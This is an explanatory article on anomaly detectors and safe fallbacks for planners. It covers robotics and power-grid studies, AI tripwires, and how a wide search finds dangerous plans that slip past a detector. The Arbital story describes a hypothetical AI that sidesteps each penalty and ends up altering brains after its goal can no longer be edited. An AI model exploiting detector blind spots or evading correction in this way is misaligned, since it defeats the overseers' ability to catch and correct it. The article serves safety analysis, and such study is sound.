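# Anomaly detectors with safe fallbacks under pressure from a powerful planner

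## The planner, the detector and the fallback

An anomaly detector with a safe fallback is a safety arrangement for machines that choose their own actions. The planner searches over possible plans and picks one by its score, a number that stands in for how well a plan does the task. The anomaly detector then measures how far the chosen plan lies from plans known to be ordinary. If the distance exceeds a set threshold, the detector raises an alarm, and the machine drops the plan and carries out a fallback, a simple action that the designers trust, such as braking, landing or handing control to a slower and more cautious program. Engineers have built such arrangements for drones, road vehicles and power networks, though often only in simulation so far. Writers on AI safety have proposed similar arrangements for far more capable AI systems.

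An anomaly detector is useful because nobody has to list the dangers beforehand. A designer who tries to write a rule for every hazard will miss some, but a detector needs only records of ordinary operation, which accumulate on their own. However, it reacts to strangeness, which is an imperfect sign of danger, so it can flag many harmless plans and miss dangerous ones that look ordinary.

Suppose a drone has to deliver a parcel to a house across a city. The planner generates candidate plans, in this case routes, and gives each plan *p* a score *U(p)*, which might be reduced for flight time and battery use. It keeps the plan with the highest score, *p\**. The detector then computes its anomaly measure, *a(p\*)*, and compares it with the threshold *t*. The drone flies the route if *a(p\*)* ≤ *t*. Otherwise, the alarm sounds and the drone executes the fallback, which is to land.

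The anomaly measure can be quite crude. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) builds one from embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes for descriptions so that similar descriptions get similar lists. The method stores the embeddings of a robot's earlier, trouble-free observations. The simplest version of the measure compares each new observation with its closest stored match, and the poorer the match, the higher the anomaly score. Its input is only the scene in front of the robot, a natural choice when the main worry is a strange environment. Other detectors also take the planned action as an input.

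### Misses and false alarms

The miss rate is the share of dangerous plans that raise no alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless plans that raise one. If 10 of 1,000 plans are dangerous, a detector with a 10% miss rate and a 5% false alarm rate catches 9 of them and also stops about 50 of the 990 harmless plans. More than four in five alarms are then false. This happens whenever dangerous plans are rare enough, even if both error rates are low.

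In *Back on Track*, Crosby, Wang and colleagues (2026) attached a monitor to a simulated robot arm doing kitchen tasks. They ran each of 3,000 trials twice from the same starting conditions, once with intervention and once without, so they knew how each run would have ended if left alone. The monitor fired on 94% of the runs that would have failed, a miss rate of 6%, and on 16% of those that would have succeeded, a false alarm rate of 16%. These rates use task failure as a stand-in for danger.

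Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous plans but also stops more harmless ones. At the extremes, the detector sends either every plan to the fallback or none. Reducing both the rate of missed dangerous plans and the rate of false alarms requires an anomaly measure that better separates dangerous plans from harmless ones.

Whether a designer can control the false alarm rate or the miss rate depends on the examples available. Sinha and colleagues (2024) had only records of ordinary operation, so they set the threshold at a quantile of those records. If 95% of ordinary cases lie at or below the threshold, about 5% of similar cases will raise a false alarm. This procedure doesn't control the miss rate, because it uses no dangerous cases. A designer who has dangerous cases can instead choose the threshold that 90% of them exceed and accept whatever false alarm rate results.

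A detector's catch rate and false-alarm rate also depend on the cases it is tested on. Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, tested a check for unsafe situations on data from a walking robot in a room under construction. With the best of three embedding models, the check caught 82% of the unsafe situations and wrongly flagged 2% of the safe ones. Prompting o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, caught every unsafe situation but wrongly flagged 30% of the safe ones. On a synthetic set of boating scenes, the embedding model that did best on the robot data did worst of the three, catching 78% of the unsafe scenes and wrongly flagging 34% of the safe ones. Another embedding model caught 97% and wrongly flagged 3%.

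### Veto or limit

In the drone example, the planner picks a plan without regard to the detector, which then passes the plan or vetoes it by triggering the fallback. Alternatively, the planner can search only among plans that will raise no alarm. In the notation above, it then maximizes *U(p)* over the plans with *a(p)* ≤ *t*.

Ganai and colleagues use a limit of this kind to construct the fallback. When a separate monitor raises an alarm, their robot plans a path to a safe place, such as an empty flat roof. The search grows a tree of possible paths and discards any state that the check flags as unsafe, such as one too close to a person on a ladder. Any path that reaches the roof has therefore passed the check at every step the search examined.

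If the top plan has one odd feature, a veto makes the system abandon the task, even when the second-best plan is ordinary and nearly as good. A limit avoids this waste by letting the planner choose the second-best plan. However, it also lets the detector's mistakes affect which plan is chosen, because a dangerous plan that the detector wrongly rates as normal stays available while the plans it flags are excluded.

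An alarm can also lead to another attempt instead of the fallback. When the monitor on Crosby and colleagues' robot arm fires, a short search looks for a corrective movement, and then the original control program resumes. This raised the success rate from 72.6% to 81.5%. The interventions saved 369 runs that would have failed and caused 102 to fail that would have succeeded. The monitor must have fired on roughly 770 failing runs, so the second attempt saved fewer than half of them, and detecting trouble was easier than correcting it. Retrying also makes the two designs harder to distinguish, because a system that replans after each veto until a plan passes behaves much like one with a limit inside its search.

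### Keeping the fallback available

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) argues that in robotics a fallback often doesn't work. A drone that loses its obstacle detection and simply descends may land in a tree or on a road. A fast vehicle that starts braking too late still hits the obstacle. In one of the paper's simulations, an aircraft taxis along a runway using position estimates from a camera-based network trained in clear morning weather. Rain starts after 20 seconds, the estimates degrade at once, and all 20 simulated runs end off the runway.

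Their remedy, fallback-safe control, requires the planner to keep the fallback within reach. It starts from a set of states, called the recovery set, in which the robot stays safe under some simple policy that uses only the sensors that still work. The drone, for example, stays safe if it is on the ground at zero speed and does nothing. At every time step, the controller computes two plans together. One pursues the task, and the other uses only the trustworthy measurements and must reach the recovery set within a fixed number of steps under any disturbances within the assumed bounds. The robot makes only moves that keep such a second plan available, so its route may be somewhat slower or longer even if the detector never raises an alarm.

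The designers then use trial runs, including runs in which perception fails, to set the alarm threshold. If the trial runs resemble the conditions of use, this guarantees that the robot will stay within its safety limits for the whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the risk the designers choose to tolerate. The guarantee holds even if the anomaly measure tracks real perception errors badly, because calibration then sets a more cautious threshold, though this makes the robot fall back too often.

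In the 2024 work, Sinha and colleagues add a second check between the alarm and the fallback. Their fast detector runs 20 times a second on the robot's own hardware. When it fires, a larger language model processes a description of the scene and either classifies the anomaly as harmless or selects which of several recovery sets the robot should head for. For example, a drone whose landing zone is covered in burning debris might divert to a grassy field. The robot keeps moving while the model runs, so the controller assumes a maximum delay of *K* time steps and plans a path to each recovery set. These paths are identical for the first *K* steps, so the robot can still reach any of the sets when the answer arrives.

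### How often the fallback runs

A more cautious threshold gives more protection but interrupts the planner more often, and Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, gives figures for both effects. In Zhang's simulation, a neural network controls the generators, batteries and transformers of a local power grid. The fallback is a conventional optimisation program that solves each period separately under explicit limits on voltage and load. To measure anomaly, several other networks each predict the range of outcomes that the proposed action could bring, and the measure rises as their predictions diverge. This check happens only after the controller has chosen an action. If the measure exceeds the threshold, the grid receives the fallback's action instead.

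Zhang set the threshold using dangerous cases, states in which the neural network controller did much worse than a reference policy. With a tolerated miss rate of 10% on those cases, the fallback ran in 75.8% of held-out episodes and removed 94.0% of the excess cost from violated grid limits in critical states. With a tolerated miss rate of 20%, the fallback ran less often, in 61.5% of episodes, but removed only 88.0% of that excess cost. These results come from simulations in a single-author preprint, and the tests concentrate on unusual conditions, so the fallback might run far less on an ordinary day.

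The same study shows that an episode's unfamiliarity can be only loosely related to the harm it causes. Zhang compared the disagreement measure with four standard novelty detectors. All five separated familiar from unfamiliar episodes about equally well. At a threshold that caught 95% of the unfamiliar episodes, they wrongly flagged between 6% and 8% of the familiar ones. But the disagreement measure had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the loss of reward, while the four standard detectors had correlations between −0.16 and −0.22, which made them useless for predicting which unfamiliar episodes would do damage.

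### Tripwires

AI safety has a similar arrangement called a tripwire. Bostrom's (2014) *Superintelligence*, a book about machines that would far exceed human intelligence, describes tripwires as one of several "capability control methods", which limit what an AI can do without changing its goals. According to *Superintelligence 13*, Grace's (2014) reading guide to the book, a tripwire tests a system without its knowledge and shuts it down if it crosses some boundary. The test may concern the system's behaviour, ability or content. Developers might also add "honey pots", which tempt a misaligned AI into revealing itself. *Tripwire*, an entry on the AI safety discussion forum LessWrong, defines the term as a mechanism that detects signs of misalignment in an advanced AI and shuts it down automatically, and doesn't mention secrecy.

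The fallback here is shutdown, which is blunter than the robot arm's. The arm goes back to work after a correction, whereas a tripped AI system stops. Grace suspects that tripwires, like other limits on capability, only stall a superintelligence and provide no way to use it safely, though she allows that this may be too pessimistic. The danger also has a different source. Rain falls on a runway regardless of where the engineers put the threshold, whereas Bostrom is concerned about a machine whose own plans are the hazard and which is very good at searching for plans.

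The error rates in the robot and power-grid work come from tests in which no one had selected plans for their ability to evade the detector. Crosby and colleagues measured their 94% and 16% on runs of the arm's original control program, and Zhang calibrated on grid states drawn from shifted patterns of load, sunlight and price. Zhang also tried falsified sensor readings, but the simulated attacker chose them to worsen the controller's estimated results, not to keep the anomaly measure low. A strong planner submits the plan that ranked highest among a very large number of candidates, and a miss rate measured on unselected plans may not hold for that plan.

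## How a wide search finds dangerous plans that look normal

When the detector constrains the search itself, the dangerous plans it misses can be extremely rare among the candidates and still make up most of the plans a powerful planner chooses.

A dangerous plan can rank highly when the score leaves out the harm it risks. If the drone's score counts only flight time and battery use, for example, a low route over a crowded market may beat every acceptable route, despite the risk to the people below. The detector flags most such routes but misses a few, which cluster near the top of the ranking. A planner that examines a handful of routes will probably never generate one of these missed routes, but a planner that examines a billion will generate many. Because it takes only the top plan, it will choose the best of them if that one outscores every harmless route.

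A planner can find dangerous plans that look normal without wishing to deceive anyone. *Goodhart's Curse*, a LessWrong entry on a term coined by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, makes the same point about flawed goals. A system that simply searches for very high scores on a measure tends to find options that the measure overrates, because many of the very high scores are overestimates. A planner with a motive to keep the detector from raising an alarm is a separate and harder case.

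### A worked example

Suppose one candidate plan in 1,000 is dangerous, and the detector misses 1% of dangerous plans and raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless ones. Plan scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for harmless plans and 3 for dangerous ones. The detector's chance of missing a dangerous plan doesn't depend on the plan's score. The planner draws candidates independently, discards those that raise an alarm, and picks the highest-scoring plan that remains.

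On average, a million candidate plans include 999,000 harmless ones, of which 949,050 raise no alarm, and 1,000 dangerous ones, of which 10 raise no alarm. About one in 95,000 unflagged plans is therefore dangerous. An engineer who checked the detector by drawing unflagged plans at random would have good reason to be satisfied with it, but the planner doesn't choose at random, so this rate doesn't apply to the plan it chooses.

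| Candidates | Unflagged dangerous plans (average) | Best unflagged harmless score (average) | Best unflagged dangerous score (average) | Chance that the chosen plan is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 3.2 | 3.0, if there is one | 0.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 29% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 10,000 | 6.1 | 6.9 | 99% |

The last column comes from adding up, over every score *x*, the chance that a dangerous unflagged plan has that score and no other unflagged plan beats it:

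*P* = ∫ *N m* φ(*x* − 3) [1 − *h* Q(*x*) − *m* Q(*x* − 3)]^(*N* − 1) d*x*

Here *N* is the number of candidates, *m* = 0.00001 is the share that are dangerous and unflagged, and *h* = 0.94905 is the share that are harmless and unflagged. The function φ is the standard normal density, and Q(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal draw exceeds *x*.

When the planner searches a thousand candidates, it is protected mostly by luck, because 99 searches out of 100 contain no dangerous plan that the detector misses. A search of a million usually contains about ten such plans. The best harmless plan still scores higher on average than the best of these, but it loses in more than a quarter of searches. With a billion candidates, the planner picks one of the dangerous plans almost every time.

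For an unflagged plan with score *x*, the odds that it is dangerous are e^(3*x* − 4.5) to 94,905. Each extra point of score multiplies these odds by about 20. They are about 1 to 1,050 at a score of 3, even at 5.3, and nearly 8 to 1 in favour of danger at 6.

Top scores rise slowly as a search widens. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a paper on picking the best of many sampled answers, restates the classical result that the highest of *N* standard normal draws averages at most √(2 ln *N*) and comes close to that for large *N*. The bound is 3.7 for a thousand draws, 5.3 for a million and 6.4 for a billion. Searching a thousand times as many plans therefore adds only one or two points to the best harmless score. In this example, that is enough to move the planner from scores where nearly all unflagged plans are harmless to scores where most are dangerous.

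The detector catches 99 of every 100 dangerous plans in all three searches, so measuring its miss rate again on all the candidates would reveal no problem.

### Retries after an alarm

Vetoing a plan after the planner chooses it avoids this result, provided that the planner can't try again after an alarm. In the example, a dangerous choice then has only a 1% chance of getting through. But designers may prefer to allow another attempt so that false alarms waste less useful work.

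If the planner proposes 100 dangerous plans in turn and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. The chance exceeds one half after 69 proposals. If the planner works down its own ranking until a plan passes, it ends up with the same plan that a limit inside the search would have returned, so the figures in the table also apply to the veto. With a billion candidates, roughly a thousand dangerous plans outscore the best harmless one, and the detector would have to flag all of them before the planner reached a harmless plan.

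The 63% figure depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If the 100 proposals are small variations on a single plan, the detector may flag all of them or none, and the chance of at least one miss could stay close to 1%. The chance is closer to 63% when the planner tries something quite different each time.

Capping the number of attempts keeps most of the benefit of retrying. If errors are independent, a single retry cuts the share of harmless tasks that end in the fallback from 5% to 0.25%, but the chance that a planner proposing only dangerous plans gets one through rises from 1% to 2%. Further retries save very few harmless tasks and keep adding to the risk.

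### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes a closely related effect in decision analysis. When a decision maker estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate, that option will on average turn out worse than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. This happens because picking the highest estimate favours options whose value was overestimated as well as options that are good.

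The expected disappointment grows with the number of options. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an introductory essay on LessWrong, considers options that are all truly worth zero, with estimates that have a standard deviation of 1. The winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 on average with three options, and by about 2 with 30. Real differences between the options reduce the effect. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to their original paper, which replaced simulation results that were too low, gives figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. As the spacing increases from 1 to 3, the expected disappointment falls from 0.54 to 0.07, and the chance of picking the best option rises from 73% to 98%.

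The curse also favours the options the decision maker knows least about. *Goodhart's Curse* gives an example with ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. The other five lose $20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. The highest of the ten estimates belongs to one of the losing actions about 90% of the time. A planner therefore tends to favour unfamiliar plans whose scores are unreliable.

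The scores in the worked example contained no random error. The error was in the detector, and the limit selected plans that the detector misjudged. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which studies AI systems that test changes to themselves and keep the apparent improvements, works out a simple case of selection by a filter. Suppose a change does harm of size *e*, and its measured effect includes random noise with a standard deviation of *e*. The noise averages zero over all trials. But the system accepts the change only if the measured effect is positive, which happens in about 16% of trials, and in those trials the measurement is too favourable by 1.53*e* on average. Similarly, an anomaly detector is wrong about every dangerous plan that passes it, however accurate it is in general.

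Smith and Winkler recommend treating estimates sceptically. The decision maker starts from a prior, a distribution of how valuable such options usually are, and moves each estimate towards it, moving less reliable estimates further. This often leaves the ranking unchanged, but it can reverse it when some estimates are less reliable than others. A reader's comment on the LessWrong essay describes ten boxes of coins. One has an almost exact label of 50. The labels on the other nine can be off by nearly 20 either way, and the highest is 60. Those nine boxes each hold 45 coins, so choosing the one labelled 60 yields fewer coins than choosing the one labelled 50.

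A designer who knew all the figures in the worked example could similarly correct for the danger. An unflagged plan with a score of 4 is dangerous about 2% of the time, and one with a score of 6 about 88% of the time, so past a certain point a higher score should make the designer more suspicious. In practice, nobody would know these figures so precisely. *Goodhart's Curse* adds that if the prior or the assumed reliabilities contain a large flaw somewhere, a wide enough search can be expected to find it. So the correction is most useful when the search is modest and the designer has good data on how past plans turned out.

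### Nearest unblocked strategies

If a search finds a dangerous plan, an obvious response is to forbid plans of that kind and search again. According to *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many articles on AI alignment, the new best plan may be the one closest to the forbidden plan that the prohibition doesn't cover. Yudkowsky calls this tendency the nearest unblocked strategy.

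The entry illustrates this with a story about an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps people with their rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin, and its programmers add a penalty for that. It switches to cocaine, so they penalize every listed drug, and it considers inventing one that isn't on the list. They extend the penalty to all drugs the AI administers by force. It then plans to build a separate machine to administer them, and later to pay people to do it. Each patch works on the cases the programmers had in mind. Eventually the AI goes back to helping with the rubbish, and the programmers believe they have solved the problem. Then its abilities grow again, and it finds a way to alter brains directly at a point when they can no longer edit its goal.

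Arbital lists three preconditions for this pattern. The system must search in a way that allows a plan close to the blocked one to meet the same criterion. The domain must be too rich for the designers to describe every relevant plan near the one they are blocking. And the designers must lack an exact definition of what they want. Tic-tac-toe fails the second condition, because anyone who forbids the centre square can check all the others and confirm that none works as a near copy of it. Chess is far too large for that, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so its designers don't have to keep patching its criteria for a good position. For a system that drives a car through a city or runs a company, designers can neither check every nearby plan nor define exactly what they want.

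Unlike the programmers' list of penalties, an anomaly detector passes only plans that resemble ordinary ones. Arbital recommends moving in this direction, from lists of banned plans towards approved categories of plan.

But the detector still has a boundary, and the search tends to push against it. Suppose the highest-scoring plan lies beyond the threshold *t*, and both the score *U(p)* and the anomaly measure *a(p)* change gradually from one plan to the next. From many of the permitted plans, the planner can then raise the score by moving closer to the forbidden one until it reaches *a(p)* = *t*. Unless some plan well inside the permitted region scores higher, the planner settles at the threshold, where a small error in the anomaly measure determines whether the plan triggers an alarm. *Goodhart's Curse* says that staying close to approved strategies avoids a huge space of possible errors,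 but that a search may also exploit mistakes in how the designers drew the boundary.

In the discussion under the Arbital entry, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed with most of the argument but doubted its importance. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build an advanced system to maximize a goal minus some improvised penalties, because that approach looked hopeless from the start. He saw the problem as a reason to avoid systems that maximize an explicitly defined goal. Yudkowsky suspected that advanced systems, including the approval-seeking designs Christiano favoured, would end up maximizing something over a rich space of options anyway once somebody worked out their details.

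### The alarm as part of the goal

Alex Turner and Garrett Baker, who also write on AI alignment, argue that adding an alarm for suspicious plans leaves the designers with the problem they started with. The alarm can be built into a new score, *U′(p)*, that equals *U(p)* when *a(p)* ≤ *t* and takes the lowest possible value otherwise. A planner that maximizes *U′* over all plans behaves like one that maximizes *U* within the detector's limit. The designers have therefore written a more complicated goal, which is safe to maximize only if it ranks plans acceptably across the entire space. On Turner and Baker's view, this amounts to specifying the goal adequately for every possible plan, which is the task the designers wanted the alarm to help them avoid.

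They don't think a wiser evaluator would solve this. Even if enhanced humans deliberated for 5,000 years over each plan, there are so many possible plans that one would probably corrupt their deliberation and get an enormous rating. They don't think a simple goal would help either, because a system that maximizes an evaluator's estimate of how many diamonds a plan will produce has the same problem as one that maximizes an estimate of human welfare. They also reject the idea that the evaluator can keep ahead of the planner because checking a plan is easier than inventing one. They argue that this may be true of plans in general, but not of plans that the planner has optimized for a high rating from that particular evaluator.

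The equivalence is mathematically correct, but "specifying the goal" somewhat overstates the designers' task. For safety, every dangerous plan must either raise an alarm or score lower than some harmless plan that doesn't raise one. If the combined score meets this condition, it can give millions of harmless plans the lowest value and rank the other harmless plans badly, and the only result will be poor performance. Meeting the condition takes less than a full account of what the designers value, and they might manage it in a narrow domain. But the condition must hold for every plan the planner can reach, and a low average miss rate doesn't establish that.

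### When the argument weakens

The selection argument depends heavily on dangerous plans having higher scores. If both kinds of plan in the worked example had the same distribution of scores, the chosen plan would have a 1 in 95,000 chance of being dangerous, however many candidates the planner examined. If the dangerous plans' mean score were 1 instead of 3, the chance would be about 0.02% with a thousand candidates, 0.08% with a million and 0.3% with a billion. This increase is much smaller than the rise to 99% with a mean of 3.

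The shape of the distributions also matters. Normal distributions thin out very quickly at the top, so a fixed advantage becomes more and more decisive as scores rise. If the tail instead shrank exponentially, by the same factor with every extra point, an advantage of 3 points would multiply the odds of danger by at most about 20. The chance that the chosen plan is dangerous would then level off near one in 4,700, even for an unlimited search. *Goodhart's Curse* says that nobody has yet convincingly set out the exact conditions under which a search goes wrong in this way. It gives a counterexample in which a proxy and the true value are positively correlated and jointly normal. Choosing the highest proxy is then still the best way to get a high true value, although the result will fall short of what the proxy indicated.

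Dangerous plans probably have some advantage in practice, because precautions usually take time, money or energy, and a score that ignores the harm rewards a plan for skipping them. The size of the advantage will vary by task. A delivery drone may gain only a few seconds from a dangerous shortcut, while a system told to maximize profit might gain enormously from fraud.

The example also assumes that the detector misses high-scoring dangerous plans as often as low-scoring ones. An exceptionally high score may be a sign that a plan is unusual, in which case the detector would flag more plans near the top. This helps only if the share of dangerous plans it misses falls by a larger factor than the share of harmless plans it passes. If both shares fall by the same factor, dangerous plans make up the same fraction of the plans that pass.

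The argument also fails if the detector is good enough that no dangerous plan it misses is within the planner's reach. One of Turner's critics pointed out that an evaluator only has to be robust enough that the planner at hand can't exploit its errors, not robust against every conceivable plan. A better detector allows a wider search, but only up to a point. In the example, cutting the miss rate from 1% to 0.01% reduces the chance of a dangerous choice among a million candidates from 29% to about 0.4%, the same as for a thousand candidates with the weaker detector. With a billion candidates, the chance with the better detector rises to 11%.

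Engineers would also find it hard to show that a detector is this good. A detector that catches all of 1,000 dangerous test plans could still, at 95% confidence, have a miss rate of 0.3%. At that rate, it would miss about three dangerous plans on average among a million candidates. To show that the miss rate is at most 0.01% at the same confidence, the detector would have to catch all of about 30,000 dangerous test plans. The test plans would also have to resemble the ones a strong planner finds, and engineers may have no examples of these until they have built the planner.

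### Systems that do not seek the highest evaluation

Turner and Baker conclude, more radically, that designers shouldn't build systems that search for whatever an evaluator rates most highly. They compare two ways a mother might raise a son who neglects his schoolwork. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing what she would rate as hard work. The two boys behave alike at first. But the boy who pursues her ratings gradually learns that they also depend on other things, such as whether he spends time near a teacher she is attracted to. If he became clever enough, he would look for the argument or trick that produces the highest possible rating. The boy who cares about working hard has no use for such a trick, because it wouldn't get any work done.

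Turner also thinks that examining every possible plan is a poor model of how capable agents reason. He says he usually considers about three plans in a planning session, and most of the selection happens through the habits that bring those three to mind. In his view, an agent that can reflect on its own reasoning would foresee that an exhaustive search will turn up plans that fool it, so it would avoid one. If he is right, a planner that really cared about delivering parcels safely would treat a route's implausibly high score as a reason to check the route again. The worked example wouldn't describe such a planner, because the planner in the example takes whichever unflagged plan scores highest.

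His critics mostly accept the case against brute-force maximizers but doubt that the alternative avoids the problem. They ask how the mother can make her son care about hard work in the first place. She has to rely on her own judgement to teach him, and a small mistake might produce a boy who loves challenges for their own sake and enrols in ever harder courses while his grades get worse. Similarly, trainers who reward an AI for making diamonds, but accidentally also reward some pictures of diamonds, may produce a system that values the pictures. Such a system has no outside evaluator to fool, but it will use all its planning ability to pursue its mistaken value.

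Turner answers that values don't have to be perfect. He argues that a brute-force maximizer fails if its evaluator badly overrates even one plan out of a vast number, whereas an agent whose values are roughly right isn't looking for the worst flaw in them. The critics reply that this depends on the size of the mistakes in each case, and they see no argument that training errors will be smaller than evaluation errors. Neither side had a capable system of either kind to test, so the comparison rests on intuition about how training shapes an AI's values.

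Considering only three plans isn't automatically safe either, because safety depends on how those three are produced. If the system's habits of thought were themselves heavily selected for high scores, the three may already include the dangerous plan. Another critic pointed out that people don't search through all possible ideas, yet they regularly invent and join destructive cults and ideologies, and that an AI as competent as a whole society might have to search as much as that society does. Turner said this raised his estimate of how common dangerous ideas are, but he considered it a side issue because he was criticizing the design that searches for them.

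Some critics also raise a practical objection. Planning is useful, and they expect developers who maximize to outcompete those who don't, so advice to abandon high-scoring plans will protect people only if nearly everyone follows it. Turner replies that he doesn't object to planning itself. He expects an exhaustive maximizer to compete less well because it must put effort into defending its evaluator against plans that its own search keeps producing.

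## What experiments show about search against an imperfect check

The worked example showed what a wide search could do under assumed score distributions, and researchers have measured a related effect in running systems. When a search for high ratings becomes strong enough, the ratings keep improving while the true results get worse.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurement, using language models that answer written prompts. Because human judgements are expensive, they replaced human judges with a large reward model, a network that rates answers. They then trained smaller reward models to predict its preferences. In one set of tests, a language model wrote *n* answers to each prompt and submitted the one that a small reward model rated highest. As *n* grew, the large reward model's rating of the submitted answers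 rose at first and then fell.

The true rating followed the curve *R* = *d*(α − β*d*), where α and β depend on the reward model and *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the submitted answers and the language model's usual ones. KL divergence, measured here in nats (units based on natural logarithms), is the average evidence an answer gives that it came from the submitted answers' distribution rather than the usual one. Picking the best of 1,000 answers corresponds to about 6 nats, and the best of 60,000 to about 10. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. They found no equally clean rule for the amount of training data, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also notes this gap.

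### A robot planner with a learned score

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, looked for the same effect in a planner that controls simulated robots. At each step, a copied policy, which is a network trained to imitate recorded behaviour, suggests a plan of 20 actions. The planner makes 256 noisy variants of this plan, simulates and scores them all, and averages them, giving more weight to those with higher scores. The robot carries out the first action of the averaged plan, and the planner starts again.

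The temperature, λ, controls the strength of the search. The planner averages the plans, weighting each in proportion to exp(score/λ). With gentle search (λ = 3), many plans influence the average. With hard search (λ = 0.01), nearly all the weight goes to the plan with the top score. The planner always examines the same number of plans, so harder search means relying more on the scores.

The scores come from a small neural network, the scorer. A labeller sees two clips of a robot's behaviour and says which is better, and the scorer learns to give that clip a higher score. In the main tests, the planner simulated its plans with the true physics, so any errors in its ratings came from the scorer.

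Two of the tasks were to make a cheetah-like body and a one-legged hopper move forward. For these, the scorers learned from 2,000 pairs labelled by crowd workers. In the other main tasks, a robot arm had to open a drawer or slide a plate, and a program produced noisy synthetic labels that agreed with the true ranking on 86–88% of pairs. The two researchers also labelled several hundred pairs themselves without knowing the true ranking.

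| Task and labels | Copied policy alone | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, 2,000 crowd labels | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, 2,000 crowd labels | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 898 (10 of 10) | 707 (18 of 20) | 504 (11 of 20) | 1,090 (10 of 10) |
| Drawer, 300 human labels | 898 (10 of 10) | 851 (20 of 20) | 216 (0 of 20) | 1,090 (10 of 10) |
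| Plate, 500 synthetic labels | 1,111 (10 of 10) | 950 (20 of 20) | 436 (15 of 20) | 1,139 (10 of 10) |

The figures are average true returns, with successful runs in brackets. Hard search did worse than gentle search in every row. The largest drop was on the drawer task with human labels, where the return was 76% below the copied policy's and the drawer never opened. When the planner used the true reward instead of a learned score, hard search beat the copied policy on every task except the hopper. The planner looked only 20 steps ahead, and the hopper tended to fall over later than that, so even perfect scores didn't reflect the fall.

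The human labels agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs where the labeller expressed a preference. Bakshi and Bose traced the failure to 55 other pairs, which the labeller had found too close to call. When they trained a scorer on all 300 pairs in their true order, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. The result was the same when they removed 55 random pairs, but the drawer never opened when they removed the 55 close ones. A planner mostly compares plans that are nearly alike, so it needs the comparisons that the labeller couldn't make.

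Harder search sometimes helped. On a window-opening task, it raised the return from 295 to between 375 and 392, depending on the number of labels. With 2,000 synthetic labels instead of 500, it also became safe on the drawer task, though not on the plate task. But the harm also appeared with a different scorer and with imperfect physics. When the scorer worked from camera images, hard search opened the drawer in 1 of 10 runs, and a planner with learned physics lost return as its search got harder.

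The experiments were small, with 10 or 20 runs in most cells and only two human labellers, who were also the researchers. The paper is an unreviewed preprint, and an AI model helped with the code and the derivations.

### Why held-out accuracy gave no warning

Engineers usually test a scorer on pairs they kept out of its training. Bakshi and Bose's scorers got between 75% and 97% of these pairs right, and the human-label scorer that never opened the drawer scored 97%.

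Held-out pairs are clips from the same recordings as the training pairs. The planner's 256 proposals test a scorer differently, because they all begin in the same state and vary only by the added noise. The drawer scorer with 500 synthetic labels got 88% of its held-out pairs right, but its scores for the planner's proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with their true returns. The hopper scorer showed the opposite mismatch, with a correlation of 0.08 with the true reward on individual recorded steps and 0.66 on the planner's proposals.

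Correlation on the proposals predicted the initial change in true return from the search to within 6% in 11 of 13 settings. It predicted only the start because a planner that follows a bad score soon reaches states outside the recorded data. In one drawer run, the arm lifted its hand into a part of the workspace that the data didn't cover.

The scorer's estimate could also mislead anyone watching the robot. On the drawer with synthetic labels, the estimated value of the run rose as its true value fell, apparently because the planner had found states that the scorer overrated. With human labels, and on the plate, the estimate fell along with the true value. Bakshi and Bose interpret this as the optimizer's curse at every step, in which the planner follows a plan that looks best by chance, then replans and follows another. An operator could notice this second kind of failure from the falling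 estimates, but in the first kind the rising estimates would suggest that the run was improving.

### How hard a planner may search

The same paper proves a result about how much search is safe when the planner knows only the typical size of the scorer's errors. Let σ be the standard deviation of the error across the *N* plans under consideration. An error that raises every plan's score equally doesn't count, because it doesn't change the choice. Let *s* measure how unevenly the planner spreads its weight. It is 0 if all plans have equal weight and √(*N* − 1) if one plan has all of it, which is about 16 for 256 plans. Then:

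true gain ≥ apparent gain − σ*s*

Both gains are relative to picking one of the plans at random, and no tighter bound holds for every possible error of that size.

Suppose the scores are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1, and σ is 0.5. The top score out of 256 is about 2.8 above the average, so always taking the top plan guarantees a true gain of only 2.8 − 0.5 × 16 = −5.2. Picking at random from the top fifth has an apparent gain of about 1.4 and an *s* of 2, so it guarantees a true gain of 0.4. Picking at random from the top half guarantees 0.3. The guarantee is therefore best when the search is moderately strong. If a planner always takes the top plan, examining more plans makes the guarantee worse, because the highest score rises very slowly while the possible error grows with the square root of *N*.

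The theorem gives the best compromise. If σ is at least as large as the standard deviation of the scores, no way of weighting the plans guarantees an improvement, and the planner shouldn't search at all. If σ is smaller, the planner should ignore every plan below some cut-off score and weight the rest in proportion to how far their scores exceed it. It should set the temperature so that λ*s* = σ.

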